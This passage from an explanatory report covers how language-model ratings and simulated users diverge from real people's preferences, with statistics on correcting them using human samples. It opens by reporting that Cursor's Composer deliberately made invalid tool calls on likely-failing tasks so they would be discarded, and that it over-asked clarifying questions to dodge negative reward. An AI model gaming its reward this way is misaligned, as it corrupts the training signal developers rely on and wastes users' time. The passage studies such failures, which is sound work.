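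Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer used a tool incorrectly, such as by giving an invalid command to read a file. Composer learned to make these errors on purpose in tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. This is also a problem of missing ratings, but here the system controls which ratings are missing. Cursor fixed it by counting the errors as failures.

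The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Suppose an edit earns +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if they remove it, while a question earns 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being kept earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so the model earns more by asking, even if the question wastes the user's time. Cursor's reward encouraged too many clarifying questions, while thumbs ratings in *CharacterFlywheel* discouraged them. Neither signal measured whether a question led to a better result. A developer could check this by giving some users the question and others an immediate attempt, then comparing how many finish the task and how long they take.

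## Ratings written by language models

Checks against real behaviour need many users and a lot of time. *Mirroring Users* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) notes that a live test of a recommender system can take weeks or months to reach statistical significance. Developers therefore often use a language-model rater, a language model that gives ratings in place of a person.

A language model can serve as a rater in three ways. It can supply the training ratings, from which a program fits the preference weights. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) give a model a written description of what someone wants, have it compare pairs of imagined outcomes, and fit linear weights to its choices. A model can also supply the test ratings by marking a finished assistant's answers, which researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge". Finally,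 it can play a user with assigned preferences. For example, a researcher might describe someone who values correctness and dislikes flattery, then have the model talk to the assistant and rate it as that person would.

Ratings written by language models are appealing because human ratings take time and money to collect. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, paid 21 people $30 to $40 an hour for 90-minute interviews that produced 1,044 judgements, or about a dollar per judgement excluding the researchers' own time. A language model can produce as many in minutes. It can also judge every new version of an assistant under the same instructions, while human volunteers get tired or drop out. Even critics such as Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, value simulated users for fast, repeatable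 experiments and broad comparisons between models.

### When one model supplies both training and test ratings

Let w be the user's weights and w_L the weights behind the ratings of a language model L. A program that fits ŵ to L's ratings gets closer to w_L as the ratings accumulate. By the error formula for held-out ratings, its expected error on further ratings from L then falls towards the noise in those ratings, so the test confirms the estimate. The user's weights w never enter the calculation. If the same estimate had to predict the user's own ratings, its error above the user's noise would approach

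(w_L − w)ᵀ Σ (w_L − w)

where Σ is again the covariance matrix of the features. No number of ratings from L could reduce this.

Suppose the user's weights are 2.25 stars for correctness, 1.5 for confidence and 0.75 for flattery, while L's are 1.5, 2.25 and 0.75, which favour a confident tone. Each feature appears in half of all answers, independently of the others, and L's ratings have noise with a standard deviation of half a star. The table shows the effect of buying more of L's ratings.

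| Ratings from L | Standard error of each weight | Error on L's held-out ratings | Extra error on the user's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 100,000 | 0.003 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

With 100,000 ratings, the predictions correlate at 0.94 with L's held-out ratings. The developer could report a weight on correctness of 1.5, with a margin of error below 0.01, even though the correct weight is 2.25.

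Checking a handful of random pairs would probably not expose the mistake. The three features have eight combinations, which form 28 pairs, and L reverses the user's order in only two of them. Both pairs compare a correct but hesitant answer with a wrong but confident one. An assistant that used L's weights to choose between two such drafts would pick the wrong answer, which the user would rate 0.75 stars lower than the correct one.

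If L supplies the training ratings and the user supplies the test ratings, enough test ratings will distinguish the extra error of 0.28 from noise. But if the developer fits the weights to the user's ratings and tests the predictions against L's, the user's true weights will have the extra error and L's weights will not, so the test will reject the right answer. Using one language model for training and another for testing helps only if their biases differ, and models often share errors.

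### Raters related to the system they judge

The rater and the assistant can also be connected through their training. Developers commonly train a small model on answers written by a larger one, then ask a large model to judge the small model's answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied cases where the model that wrote the training answers is also the judge or is related to it. The small model picks up the large model's style and format, and the judge then rewards them.

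In the running example, suppose training on L's answers raises the share of an assistant's answers that are confident by 30 percentage points and lowers the share that are correct by 25 points. The user's average rating of the assistant then falls by 0.11 stars, while L's rises by 0.30 stars.

To measure the effect, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of a student on each set of answers, then had the large models judge the students against each other on two benchmarks. Let W(i, j) be the share of comparisons that student i wins when model j is the judge, and let A_i be student i's average win rate under the two judges i and j. The preference leakage score is

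½ [ (W(i, i) − A_i) / A_i + (W(j, j) − A_j) / A_j ]

If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other student 40%, both averages are 50% and the score is 20%. The table gives the scores averaged over the two benchmarks.

| Models that wrote the data and judged | Student: Mistral 7B | Student: Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
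| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

A score of 23.6% corresponds to a split of about 62% to 38% that reverses when the judge changes. A developer who used only one judge could therefore pick the wrong student as the winner.

All the large scores involve Gemini, so the problem may depend on how much two judges' preferences differ. Because the score measures only disagreement between judges, the score for GPT-4o and Llama would stay near zero if both overrated confident answers to the same degree. Ratings from either model would then mislead a developer whose users care more about correctness.

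Leakage is greater when the model that wrote the student's training data and the model that judges are more closely related. In follow-up tests with the Mistral student, the leakage score was 23.6% when the same model did both, 19.3% when one model descended from the other and the training used the same instructions, 8.9% when the two came from the same series, and 2.8% when they came from the same family but different series. The score also rose with the share of the student's training data that came from the related model.

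Li and colleagues found the bias strongest on subjective questions, the kind that preference weights are meant to settle. They also found it hard to detect, partly because most developers do not disclose their training data. Arena-Hard, one of the two benchmarks, ranks AI systems in almost the same order as human voters do (rank correlation 0.967). Judges can evidently rank a wide range of systems well and still favour a related model when two systems are close in quality.

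### Predicting what one person will like

The circularity would be harmless if w_L were close to w, so researchers have compared models' ratings with people's. Balepur and colleagues did this with MyScholarQA, a tool that infers a scientist's profile from papers the scientist selects, suggests ways to tailor a research report, and then writes it. The tool compared well with other research tools when the users were invented and a language model was the judge. Then 21 computer scientists who already used such tools tried it on their own questions.

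Users were satisfied with 73% of the system's output. Their complaints about the rest revealed nine common kinds of error that the earlier tests had missed. Profiles used terms from the wrong field or generalized from one paper to all of a person's work. Suggested changes to a report were often too narrow, and some strayed from the question. Reports were too vague, came in the wrong format or ignored an instruction.

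Balepur and colleagues then tested whether better-informed judges could have caught these errors. They gave four language models a definition of each kind of error, six worked examples, and the same background information the user had seen. For every output a user disliked, the test included two that the same user liked, one chosen for its similar style. None of the judges predicted satisfaction significantly better than a majority-class baseline, which always gives the most common answer.

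This is a poor result, but it does not prove that the judges knew nothing. With two liked outputs for every disliked one, a baseline that always answers "liked" is right 67% of the time. Now take a judge that catches 60% of the disliked outputs and wrongly flags 30% of the liked ones. Its accuracy is

0.6 × 1/3 + 0.7 × 2/3 = 67%

so it only ties with the baseline, although its warnings contain real information. Such a judge could help a developer decide which outputs to show to people first. It could not replace the people, because half of its warnings would be false.

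Few researchers would have noticed the problem. Balepur and colleagues examined 31 papers on personalisation from the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading conference on language technology. All 31 evaluated their systems offline; 18 used datasets of synthetic users, and 17 used language-model judges. Only two also ran studies with real users.

*How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, September 2026) distinguishes agreement with a group's ratings from agreement with its individual members' ratings. The study used ratings from 321 Japanese high-school students who had answered biology questions and received written feedback on their answers. The feedback came in six styles, such as encouraging or comprehensive, and the students rated it on six criteria, such as clarity, using a three-point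 scale. Six language models then rated the same feedback.

For the group comparison, the researchers averaged the ratings for each combination of style and criterion, which gave 36 pairs of averages. The table shows the rank correlation between the models' averages and the students'. The second column shows the results when the models also received personality profiles drawn from the student population.

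| Model | Without profiles | With personality profiles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.06 | 0.16 |

With only 36 pairs, each correlation has a standard error of very roughly 0.15, so most differences between neighbouring models could easily be due to chance. Several models nevertheless predicted fairly well which kinds of feedback students rated highly. The profiles brought all six models' average scores closer to the students' but did not reliably improve the order, so in terms of the linear model they mostly corrected the baseline.

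Agreement with individual students was far weaker. Given no information about the student, many models had correlations of only around 0.1 with single ratings. Some of the drop is unavoidable. If differences between the group's averages account for 10% of the variation in single ratings, a model that predicted every average exactly would have a correlation of √0.1 ≈ 0.32 with those ratings. The rest of the variation comes from students' own tastes, which the model would have to learn, and unpredictable noise.

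Showing a model six of the student's other evaluations helped in every case and raised the best correlation to 0.479. The examples may have shown the model which feedback each student prefers, or only how high that student's marks usually are. Some students give high marks to nearly everything and others rarely do, and six examples are enough to reveal this. Because Furuhashi and colleagues pooled all the students in one correlation, knowing each student's usual mark would raise it even if the model could not predict which feedback that student preferred. Calculating correlations separately for each student would help to tell the two explanations apart.

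When the models disagreed with the students, they also tended to give higher scores. In 92 cases, at least two models scored a piece of feedback more than one point above the students' average. Comprehensive feedback accounted for 34 of these cases and step-by-step instructions for 16. The models seem to weight completeness more heavily than the students do. Some high scores came with the justification that the feedback agreed with a teacher's explanation, although the models had not been given one.

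### Playing a customer

When a language model plays a user, the researcher assigns the preference weights, as in a recovery test with planted weights. The intended weights are therefore known, but no formula guarantees that the model's ratings will follow them. Suppose the researcher tells the model to play someone who dislikes flattery, with a weight of −0.75, but the model's tendency to be polite keeps it from marking flattering answers down. Its ratings then reflect a weight of zero. A perfect learning method will recover that zero, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that the method failed.

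*CustomerSim* (2026) tested language models as shoppers with assigned preferences and found that even leading models were often too lenient, accepting products with features their instructions listed as dealbreakers. Further training made their decisions substantially more faithful, even for kinds of product left out of the training, but a gap between simulated and human shoppers remained. Prompting the models to write more like people made them sound more human but follow their assigned preferences much less closely.

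Zhou and colleagues compared 31 customer simulators with 451 real people who had the same instructions. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests to an airline or a shop while a language model plays the customer. In their version, people played the customer in 165 tasks, with three people per task.

The simulated customers were easier to serve. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with a simulator. Of GPT-4o's messages, 1% were short and 49% were polite, compared with 29% and 15% of people's. Simulators tended to give all the details at once and to change the subject gently when the agent made a mistake.

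After each conversation, the customers completed a survey about the agent, with scales of three to five points. Compared with people, GPT-5.1 scored the agent 1.11 points higher for seeming human and 0.83 points higher for willingness to use it again, but 0.15 points lower for task success. A bias that varies in size and direction between qualities distorts the inferred weights, whereas a constant bias, such as an extra half star on every rating, only shifts the baseline.

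Zhou and colleagues also combined six measures of resemblance to people into an index from 0 to 100. People compared with other people scored 92.7, and the best simulator scored 76.0. Outside the GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better simulators. Four small models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or human conversation scored between 46.9 and 67.2. In a trial on 50 tasks, adding a description of how simulators differ from people to the prompt lowered GPT-5 mini's score from 70.9 to 64.6, because fixing some habits made others worse.

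The people in that study were themselves playing roles, so none of them could decide they no longer wanted the flight. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) studied customers who could leave. They were parents using a Chinese matchmaking service for their adult children and chatting with an AI sales agent. Of 2,790 conversations, 793 ended in a verified payment.

Chen picked up to three points in each of 374 conversations, about half of them with eventual buyers. At each point, Chen gave a language model the conversation so far and facts about the parent, such as income and housing, and had it write the parent's next message. A second language model then rated the real and simulated messages on a five-point scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

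Eventual buyers and their simulated versions differed by only 0.09 steps on average, but simulated non-buyers were 0.40 steps too interested. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of their messages and weighed up a purchase in 21.9%, compared with 13.5% and 40.1% for their simulated versions. Where a real parent wrote "busy", the simulated one asked about the price. Despite the small average difference for buyers, the simulated buyers also weighed up a purchase too often, in 46.6% of messages compared with 33.7% for the real ones.

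Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient. The average error over all customers fell from +0.24 to −0.04 steps, but non-buyers were still slightly too interested (+0.10) and buyers were now too reluctant (−0.19). Chen concludes that the instruction only moved the error from one group to the other.

That conclusion is too harsh, because a perfect simulator would produce the same pattern. Suppose half of the parents reply "busy" and half ask about the price, and that 20% of the first group and 40% of the second eventually pay. A perfect simulator given only the conversation so far will also reply "busy" half the time. But 57% of the parents who never pay replied "busy", compared with 33% of those who do. The simulated parents will therefore look too interested compared with real parents who never pay, and too reluctant compared with those who do, because the simulator's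 replies can't depend on how the conversation will end. The instructed simulator may be better than it appears.

Even if this argument is correct, the original simulator's average over both groups was too high. The error was largest after a sales pitch, when 45% of real parents considered a purchase, compared with 75% of simulated ones. After a neutral question, the two figures differed by about one percentage point. A sales agent trained on simulated parents would therefore learn that pitches work much better than they do. No person checked the labels on the five-step scale, but Chen repeated part of the analysis with labels from a different model and found a similar gap between non-buyers and buyers.

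### Where agreement is better

Language models do best when the target is an average over many people, when someone has already written down what matters, or when the models have been trained on real choices of the same kind.

*What Makes a Sale?* (2026) had simulated buyers rate 120 products and compared the overall distribution of their ratings with that of 18,443 Amazon reviews. In the real reviews, 68.7% of ratings had five stars and 11.1% had one, with fewer in between. The simulated ratings had the same general shape, but with too many two-star ratings and too few three-star ones. Each simulated buyer received the text of real customers' reviews, without the stars, as its own experience of the product. The result is therefore good evidence that a model can turn what people write into plausible ratings. It provides little evidence about preference weights, because shuffling the ratings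 among the products would leave the distribution unchanged.

The experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested weights more directly, because the true reward was known. They covered pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and motorway traffic, with two rewards for each. A language model described each reward in words, in as much detail as a careful person might manage. Another model read the description and compared pairs of imagined outcomes. The program then fitted weights to that model's choices, assuming they contained no random errors.

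The researchers scored the fitted rewards with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, the measure of agreement between rankings on which 1 is perfect. The fitted rewards scored 0.85 and 0.89 for insulin, 0.74 for one of the pandemic rewards and 0.95 for one of the traffic rewards. The other pandemic and traffic rewards scored much lower. When a model wrote the reward function directly from the same description, the first insulin score was only 0.27. Comparisons can therefore be a good way to get a model to apply stated priorities. The method still depends on an accurate description of those priorities, which users cannot give if they do not know how much flattery affects their ratings.

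The strongest evidence about individuals comes from models trained on real behaviour. Wei and colleagues collected records of what people had watched, read, bought or played in eight domains. They turned each record into a test in which a model is given a person's profile and history and picks, from a list of five items, the one the person chose. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,000 selected examples and tested it on people whose records were not in the training data.

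| | Constructed lists, seven domains | Real lists of news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20% | 20% |
| Small model before training | 22.7% | 19.9% |
| Small model after training | 55.0% | 34.0% |
| GPT-5 | 42.2% | 33.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 47.7% | 34.8% |

The small model performed at about chance level before training. After training, it beat much larger models on the constructed lists and roughly matched them on the real ones. The larger models did far better than chance without special training. More capable models were usually better at this task, unlike in Zhou and colleagues' role-play.

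The two columns are not equally reliable. Most datasets do not record which other items a person saw, so Wei and colleagues built the lists by combining the item the person chose with others picked at random or by similarity. The training lists were built the same way, so the model may have learned to recognise the item that the procedure did not pick. The news lists contain articles that people saw but did not choose, and on those lists the trained model is still wrong about two times in three. Some of those errors are unavoidable, because people do not always choose consistently.

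The selection of training examples may also favour predictable people. For each record, language models wrote several possible accounts of the person's reasoning and predicted a choice from each. Wei and colleagues discarded the record if no prediction matched the person's actual choice. This removes accidental clicks, but also records from people whose choices the models predict poorly.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether the simulator could improve recommenders. They added its responses to recommendations to a recommender's training data, then measured what share of the items users went on to choose appeared in the recommender's top ten suggestions. For one film recommender, the share rose from 8.8% to 10.0%. The untrained version of the simulator raised it to 9.5%, so about half of the gain did not depend on training the simulator. For one video game recommender, the trained simulator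 raised the share from 8.9% to 9.5%, and the untrained version made no difference.

The simulator always has to pick one of the five items. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the data omit people who looked at a list and left without choosing anything. Even a model trained on real choices therefore does not learn when a user would do this.

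## Checking language-model ratings against a sample of people

A developer who can afford only 200 human ratings could have a language model rate 10,000 more answers, then use the human ratings to measure and correct the model's errors. Some developers may hope to avoid paying for human ratings at all by asking several models and trusting the ratings they agree on.

### Agreement between models

Suppose people would give an assistant's answers 3.7 stars on average, and three models estimate 4.2, 4.3 and 4.4. The models nearly agree, but their average is 0.6 stars too high. Comparing models, like comparing different ways of questioning a user, does not reveal an error that all of them share.

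In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) measured the error that language models share. The study used 60 questions from two international opinion surveys, along with answers from people in 12 countries. Six models from four families repeatedly answered each question as a randomly chosen person from a given country. For each answer option, Zerhoudi averaged the models' estimates of the share of a country's people who choose it and of the difference in that share between two countries. Zerhoudi defined disagreement as the average distance between the six estimates and their mean.

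An estimate was valid if it came within ten percentage points of the human figure. Zerhoudi judged validity only when the 95% confidence interval for the error lay entirely inside or entirely outside that limit.

The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well disagreement among the models identifies invalid estimates. It is the probability that the models disagree more about a randomly chosen invalid estimate than about a randomly chosen valid one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.71 for single shares and 0.87 for differences between countries.

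The difference probably arises because the models share many of their errors. Shared error made up 58% of the error variance for single shares, and it does not show up as disagreement between the models. About 65% of it was the same in every country; for example, the models might overstate an option's popularity by 15 points everywhere. Subtracting one country's share from another's removes this constant error, so disagreement between the models accounts for more of the remaining error.

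Zerhoudi tested this explanation using people's answers from seven countries. He calculated the models' average error on each option and subtracted it from the estimates for the other five countries. The mean error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points, still above the ten-point limit. Corrections taken from unrelated questions raised it to 24.6 points. The correction didn't change how much the six models disagreed, because it moved all their estimates by the same amount.

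The AUC of 0.87 may overstate how useful disagreement is, because it includes every answer option, and models can easily agree, correctly, that an unpopular option is unpopular in both countries. When Zerhoudi kept only the option that the models chose most often for each question, the AUC fell to 0.61 for differences and 0.35 for single shares. An AUC of 0.35 means the models tended to disagree less about the invalid estimates than about the valid ones.

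Disagreement can still help a developer decide what to show to people first. Zerhoudi simulated referring the 20% of country comparisons with the most disagreement to human respondents. This lowered the invalid share of the remaining conclusive comparisons from 63.7% to 54.8%. The published counts imply that about 60% of the referred comparisons were clearly invalid and hardly any were clearly valid, so disagreement was a good way to choose them. But errors were so common that even if every referred comparison had been invalid, about 39% of the remaining conclusive ones would have been invalid too. About half of the comparisons that were not referred had no conclusive verdict.

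The percentages come from opinion surveys, so they do not apply to preference weights, but part of the reasoning does. If every model overrates confident answers, comparing the models with each other will not reveal the mistake. A comparison between two groups of users could still be right if the models overrate confidence equally for both.

### Correcting an average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general way to combine a few human measurements with many machine predictions. Suppose a language model rates 10,000 answers and gives them 4.2 stars on average. For another 200 answers, drawn at random from the same source, the developer has both the model's ratings, which average 4.3, and people's, which average 3.7. The model rates these answers 0.6 stars too high, so the developer subtracts 0.6 from its average on the 10,000:

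corrected mean = 4.2 − (4.3 − 3.7) = 3.6

The result is lower than the people's average of 3.7 because the model's ratings suggest that the 200 answers are slightly better than usual. Any bias in the model cancels out on average, because the model's expected rating is added once and subtracted once, which leaves only what people would have given.

The uncertainty comes from both samples:

standard error = √( Var(model − human)/200 + Var(model)/10,000 )

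Suppose the model's ratings and the human ratings each have a standard deviation of one star and correlate at 0.7. The variance of their difference is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.7 = 0.6, so the standard error of the corrected estimate is √(0.003 + 0.0001) = 0.056, and its 95% interval runs from 3.49 to 3.71. With the human ratings alone, the standard error would be 0.071 and the interval would run from 3.56 to 3.84. The developer would need about 320 human ratings to match the precision of the corrected estimate.

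If the correlation were only 0.3, the variance of the difference would be 1.4 and the standard error 0.084, so the developer would do better to ignore the model. *PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by applying only a fraction λ of the adjustment:

corrected mean = 3.7 + λ(4.2 − 4.3)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the model, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the model is biased. When both sets of ratings have the same standard deviation, the best λ is almost equal to their correlation r. With n human ratings and N further model ratings, the variance is then the variance from human ratings alone multiplied by

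1 − r² / (1 + n/N)

The table applies this to the example.

| Correlation | Standard error with λ = 1 | Standard error with the best λ | Human ratings needed for the same precision as the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.070 | 202 |
| 0.3 | 0.084 | 0.068 | 219 |
| 0.5 | 0.071 | 0.061 | 265 |
| 0.7 | 0.056 | 0.051 | 385 |
| 0.9 | 0.033 | 0.032 | 971 |

Collecting more ratings from the model barely helps. At a correlation of 0.7, an unlimited number would raise the 385 in the table only to 392. People's inconsistency also limits the gain. At the earlier reliability of 0.64, which caps the correlation at 0.8, 200 human ratings are worth at most about 556. Furuhashi and colleagues' best correlation with individual students' ratings was 0.479, at which 200 human ratings would be worth at most 260.

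Gains are larger where the model predicts well. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 human labels with an image classifier and 449 without it. Predicting people's decisions is harder. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that added 100,000 model predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas. The combined data were at most as informative as 11,275 human decisions. By the formula above, that gain corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between the predictions and the human decisions.

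### Correcting the weights

A model can be right on average and still give the wrong weights. Suppose half of all answers are flattering, and the model rates the flattering answers 0.3 stars too high and the rest 0.3 stars too low. Its average error is zero, but its weight on flattery is 0.6 stars too high. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which a model's labels were 90% accurate. A regression on those labels had a bias of roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

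Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their correction to linear regression. The developer fits weights to the model's ratings of the 10,000 answers, then fits a second set to the differences between the model's ratings and people's on the 200, and subtracts:

corrected weights = weights from model ratings − weights from (model − human)

The earlier model L has weights of 1.5 for correctness, 2.25 for confidence and 0.75 for flattery. If a user's weights are 2.25, 1.5 and 0.75 in the same order, then L's ratings minus the user's have weights of −0.75, 0.75 and 0, apart from noise. Subtracting these from L's weights gives the user's weights.

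However, this estimate is less precise than one that ignores L. Suppose the user's ratings contain noise with a standard deviation of one star, and L's contain independent noise with a standard deviation of half a star. As before, each feature appears in half of all answers. Regression on the user's 200 ratings alone estimates each weight with a standard error of 0.14, compared with 0.16 for the full correction. The best λ is zero, even though the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.71 and using L's ratings would nearly double the information about the user's average rating.

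L's ratings correlate with the user's because both depend on the same three features, which the regression already includes. L's ratings can make the estimated weights more precise only if they help predict the part of the user's ratings that the features don't explain. For example, jokes might raise both the user's ratings and L's without being one of the features. If the unexplained parts of their ratings correlated at 0.6, the 200 human ratings combined with L's would estimate the weights about as precisely as 309 human ratings alone.

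*Generative Augmented Inference of LLM-generated Data for Market Research* (2026) describes a case where this approach had little to offer. People chose between vaccines, and GPT-4o predicted their choices from the same attributes that were already in the regression. Its predictions were barely better than guessing, and they added no information about a person's choice beyond what the attributes already provided.

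A method can still improve the weights in such a case by assuming that the model's preferences resemble people's in some simple way. *Large Language Models for Market Research* (2024), also on vaccine choices, first pooled 50 human responses with model-generated ones, treating them as equally trustworthy. Adding more of the model's responses did not reduce the error, and with most models it increased it. The paper's corrected estimator did better than both this pooling and the human data alone. Even a rough indication of what people value can help, because estimates from 50 responses are noisy.

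*DIAL* (2026) combines comparisons made by people and by language models, assuming a particular relationship between their scores. A setting controls how much the models' comparisons count. These comparisons can make the estimate more precise if the assumed relationship holds exactly. When it holds only approximately, counting them less makes the estimate less vulnerable to the error in that assumption, but also less precise.

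The correction also works for choices. Suppose a model sees 10,000 pairs of answers that differ only in flattery and picks the flattering answer in 80% of them. In another 200 pairs, the model picks it 82% of the time and people pick it 62% of the time. The corrected share is 80 − (82 − 62) = 60%. The weight on flattery is therefore log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, compared with 1.39 from the model's choices alone. With several features, Angelopoulos and colleagues apply the same correction to the equations that determine the logistic regression weights.

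### Choosing the people and the answers

The human sample has to represent the answers and users that the developer wants to know about. Suppose half of the 10,000 answers concern homework, which the model rates 0.6 stars too high, and half concern travel, which it rates 0.2 stars too high. The right correction is to subtract 0.4 stars from the model's average rating. If people rate only homework answers, the developer will subtract 0.6 and get an average that is 0.2 stars too low. The confidence interval will not account for this error, because it assumes a representative sample.

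Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to adjust for a known difference in the mix of cases by reweighting the human ratings, as Schnabel and colleagues did for selective ratings. The adjustment again requires some human ratings for every type of case, and it assumes that people would rate the same answer the same way in both samples.

Sending only disputed answers to people creates a similar problem. Suppose the model rates 1,000 disputed answers one star too high and the other 9,000 half a star too high, for an average error of 0.55. If people rate 100 answers of each kind, the average error in that sample is 0.75. Weighting the two groups by their shares of all 10,000 answers gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. The developer can therefore have people rate more of the disputed answers, as long as every answer has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. Hullman and colleagues describe a method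 by Egami and colleagues that uses these selection probabilities.

The number of people matters as well as the number of ratings. Suppose ten people rate 20 answers each, and differences between people account for 20% of the variance in the gap between the model's ratings and theirs. For estimating the average gap, these 200 ratings are worth only

200 / (1 + 19 × 0.2) = 42

ratings from 42 different people. Even a perfectly representative group of people gives a correction for the average user. Correcting the weights for one person takes ratings from that person, and there may be too few of them.

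The developer also must not use the 200 ratings to prepare the model. If the developer rewrites the prompt until the model's ratings match those 200, the correction will be too small.

If all these conditions hold, the method estimates the ratings people would have given, including mistakes such as the 0.3 stars that flattery added in the earlier example. If the model ignores flattery, it gives flattery a weight of zero, which people would endorse, but the correction changes that weight to 0.3.

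### Relying on past studies

A developer who releases a new version every week may want to collect human ratings once and reuse the correction. Hullman and colleagues argue that a good match between model and human ratings in past studies cannot guarantee a good match in a new one. The past studies or their results may have been in the model's training data. Even if they were not, small errors related to the features can distort the new weights. In a review of 53 studies that compared models with human participants, only one tested the models' predictions on new scenarios.

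Past success at reproducing human results can also be uninformative. Hullman and colleagues describe a study in which Cui and colleagues had language models repeat 156 psychology and management experiments. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. If both figures held for the same model, a significant result from it would be no evidence that people would show the effect.

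Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, work out when a developer could use old human data to interpret a model's ratings of a new version. The developer first learns what human rating to expect for each model rating, given what is known about the user. Two conditions then have to hold:

- **Surrogacy:** once we know the model's rating and the user's characteristics, knowing which version wrote the answer does not help to predict the human rating.
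- **Comparability:** the relationship between model ratings and human ratings is the same in the old data and the new.

Surrogacy fails if a new version flatters more and the model's ratings don't reflect flattery. For example, a model rating of 4 might correspond to a human rating of 3.7 stars for the old version and 4 for the new one. A test on the old version's answers could not reveal this, because those answers contain too little flattery. Persson and colleagues' simulation of the problem is not very convincing. The calibrated estimate missed the true effect by 0.12 for the old comparison and by 0.14 for the new one, although the new effect was more than twice as large.

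For their test on real data, Persson and colleagues used 417 experiments by the news site Upworthy. In each experiment, visitors saw one of two headlines for the same article, and only one of the headlines was a question. Phrasing the headline as a question lowered the click rate by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini's predictions, averaged over ten attempts per headline, recovered 39% of this effect. Calibrating the predictions on other experiments raised this to 48% with a linear method and to 62% and 68% with two more flexible methods. The flexible methods' estimates were therefore still about a third too small. Persson and colleagues conclude that flexible calibration closes the gap, because the difference from the human effect was not statistically significant, but the estimates were uncertain enough that a real shortfall could have gone undetected.

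Persson and colleagues therefore recommend considering a small human trial of each new version. They suggest choosing its size n to minimise

n × cost per person + expected cost of a wrong decision

Suppose a rating costs a dollar, ratings have a standard deviation of one star, and the developer divides them equally between the old version and the new one. If the developer uses only human ratings, and misjudging the difference between versions by more than 0.1 stars would cost $10,000, the best sample size is about 1,350 ratings in total. If the mistake would cost $100,000, it is about 2,900. A reliable estimate from a language model would reduce these numbers, but that estimate is harder to trust when the new version is unlike any before it. Hullman and colleagues point out that by the time researchers have enough human responses to estimate a model's bias well, they may have enough to answer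 the question without the model.
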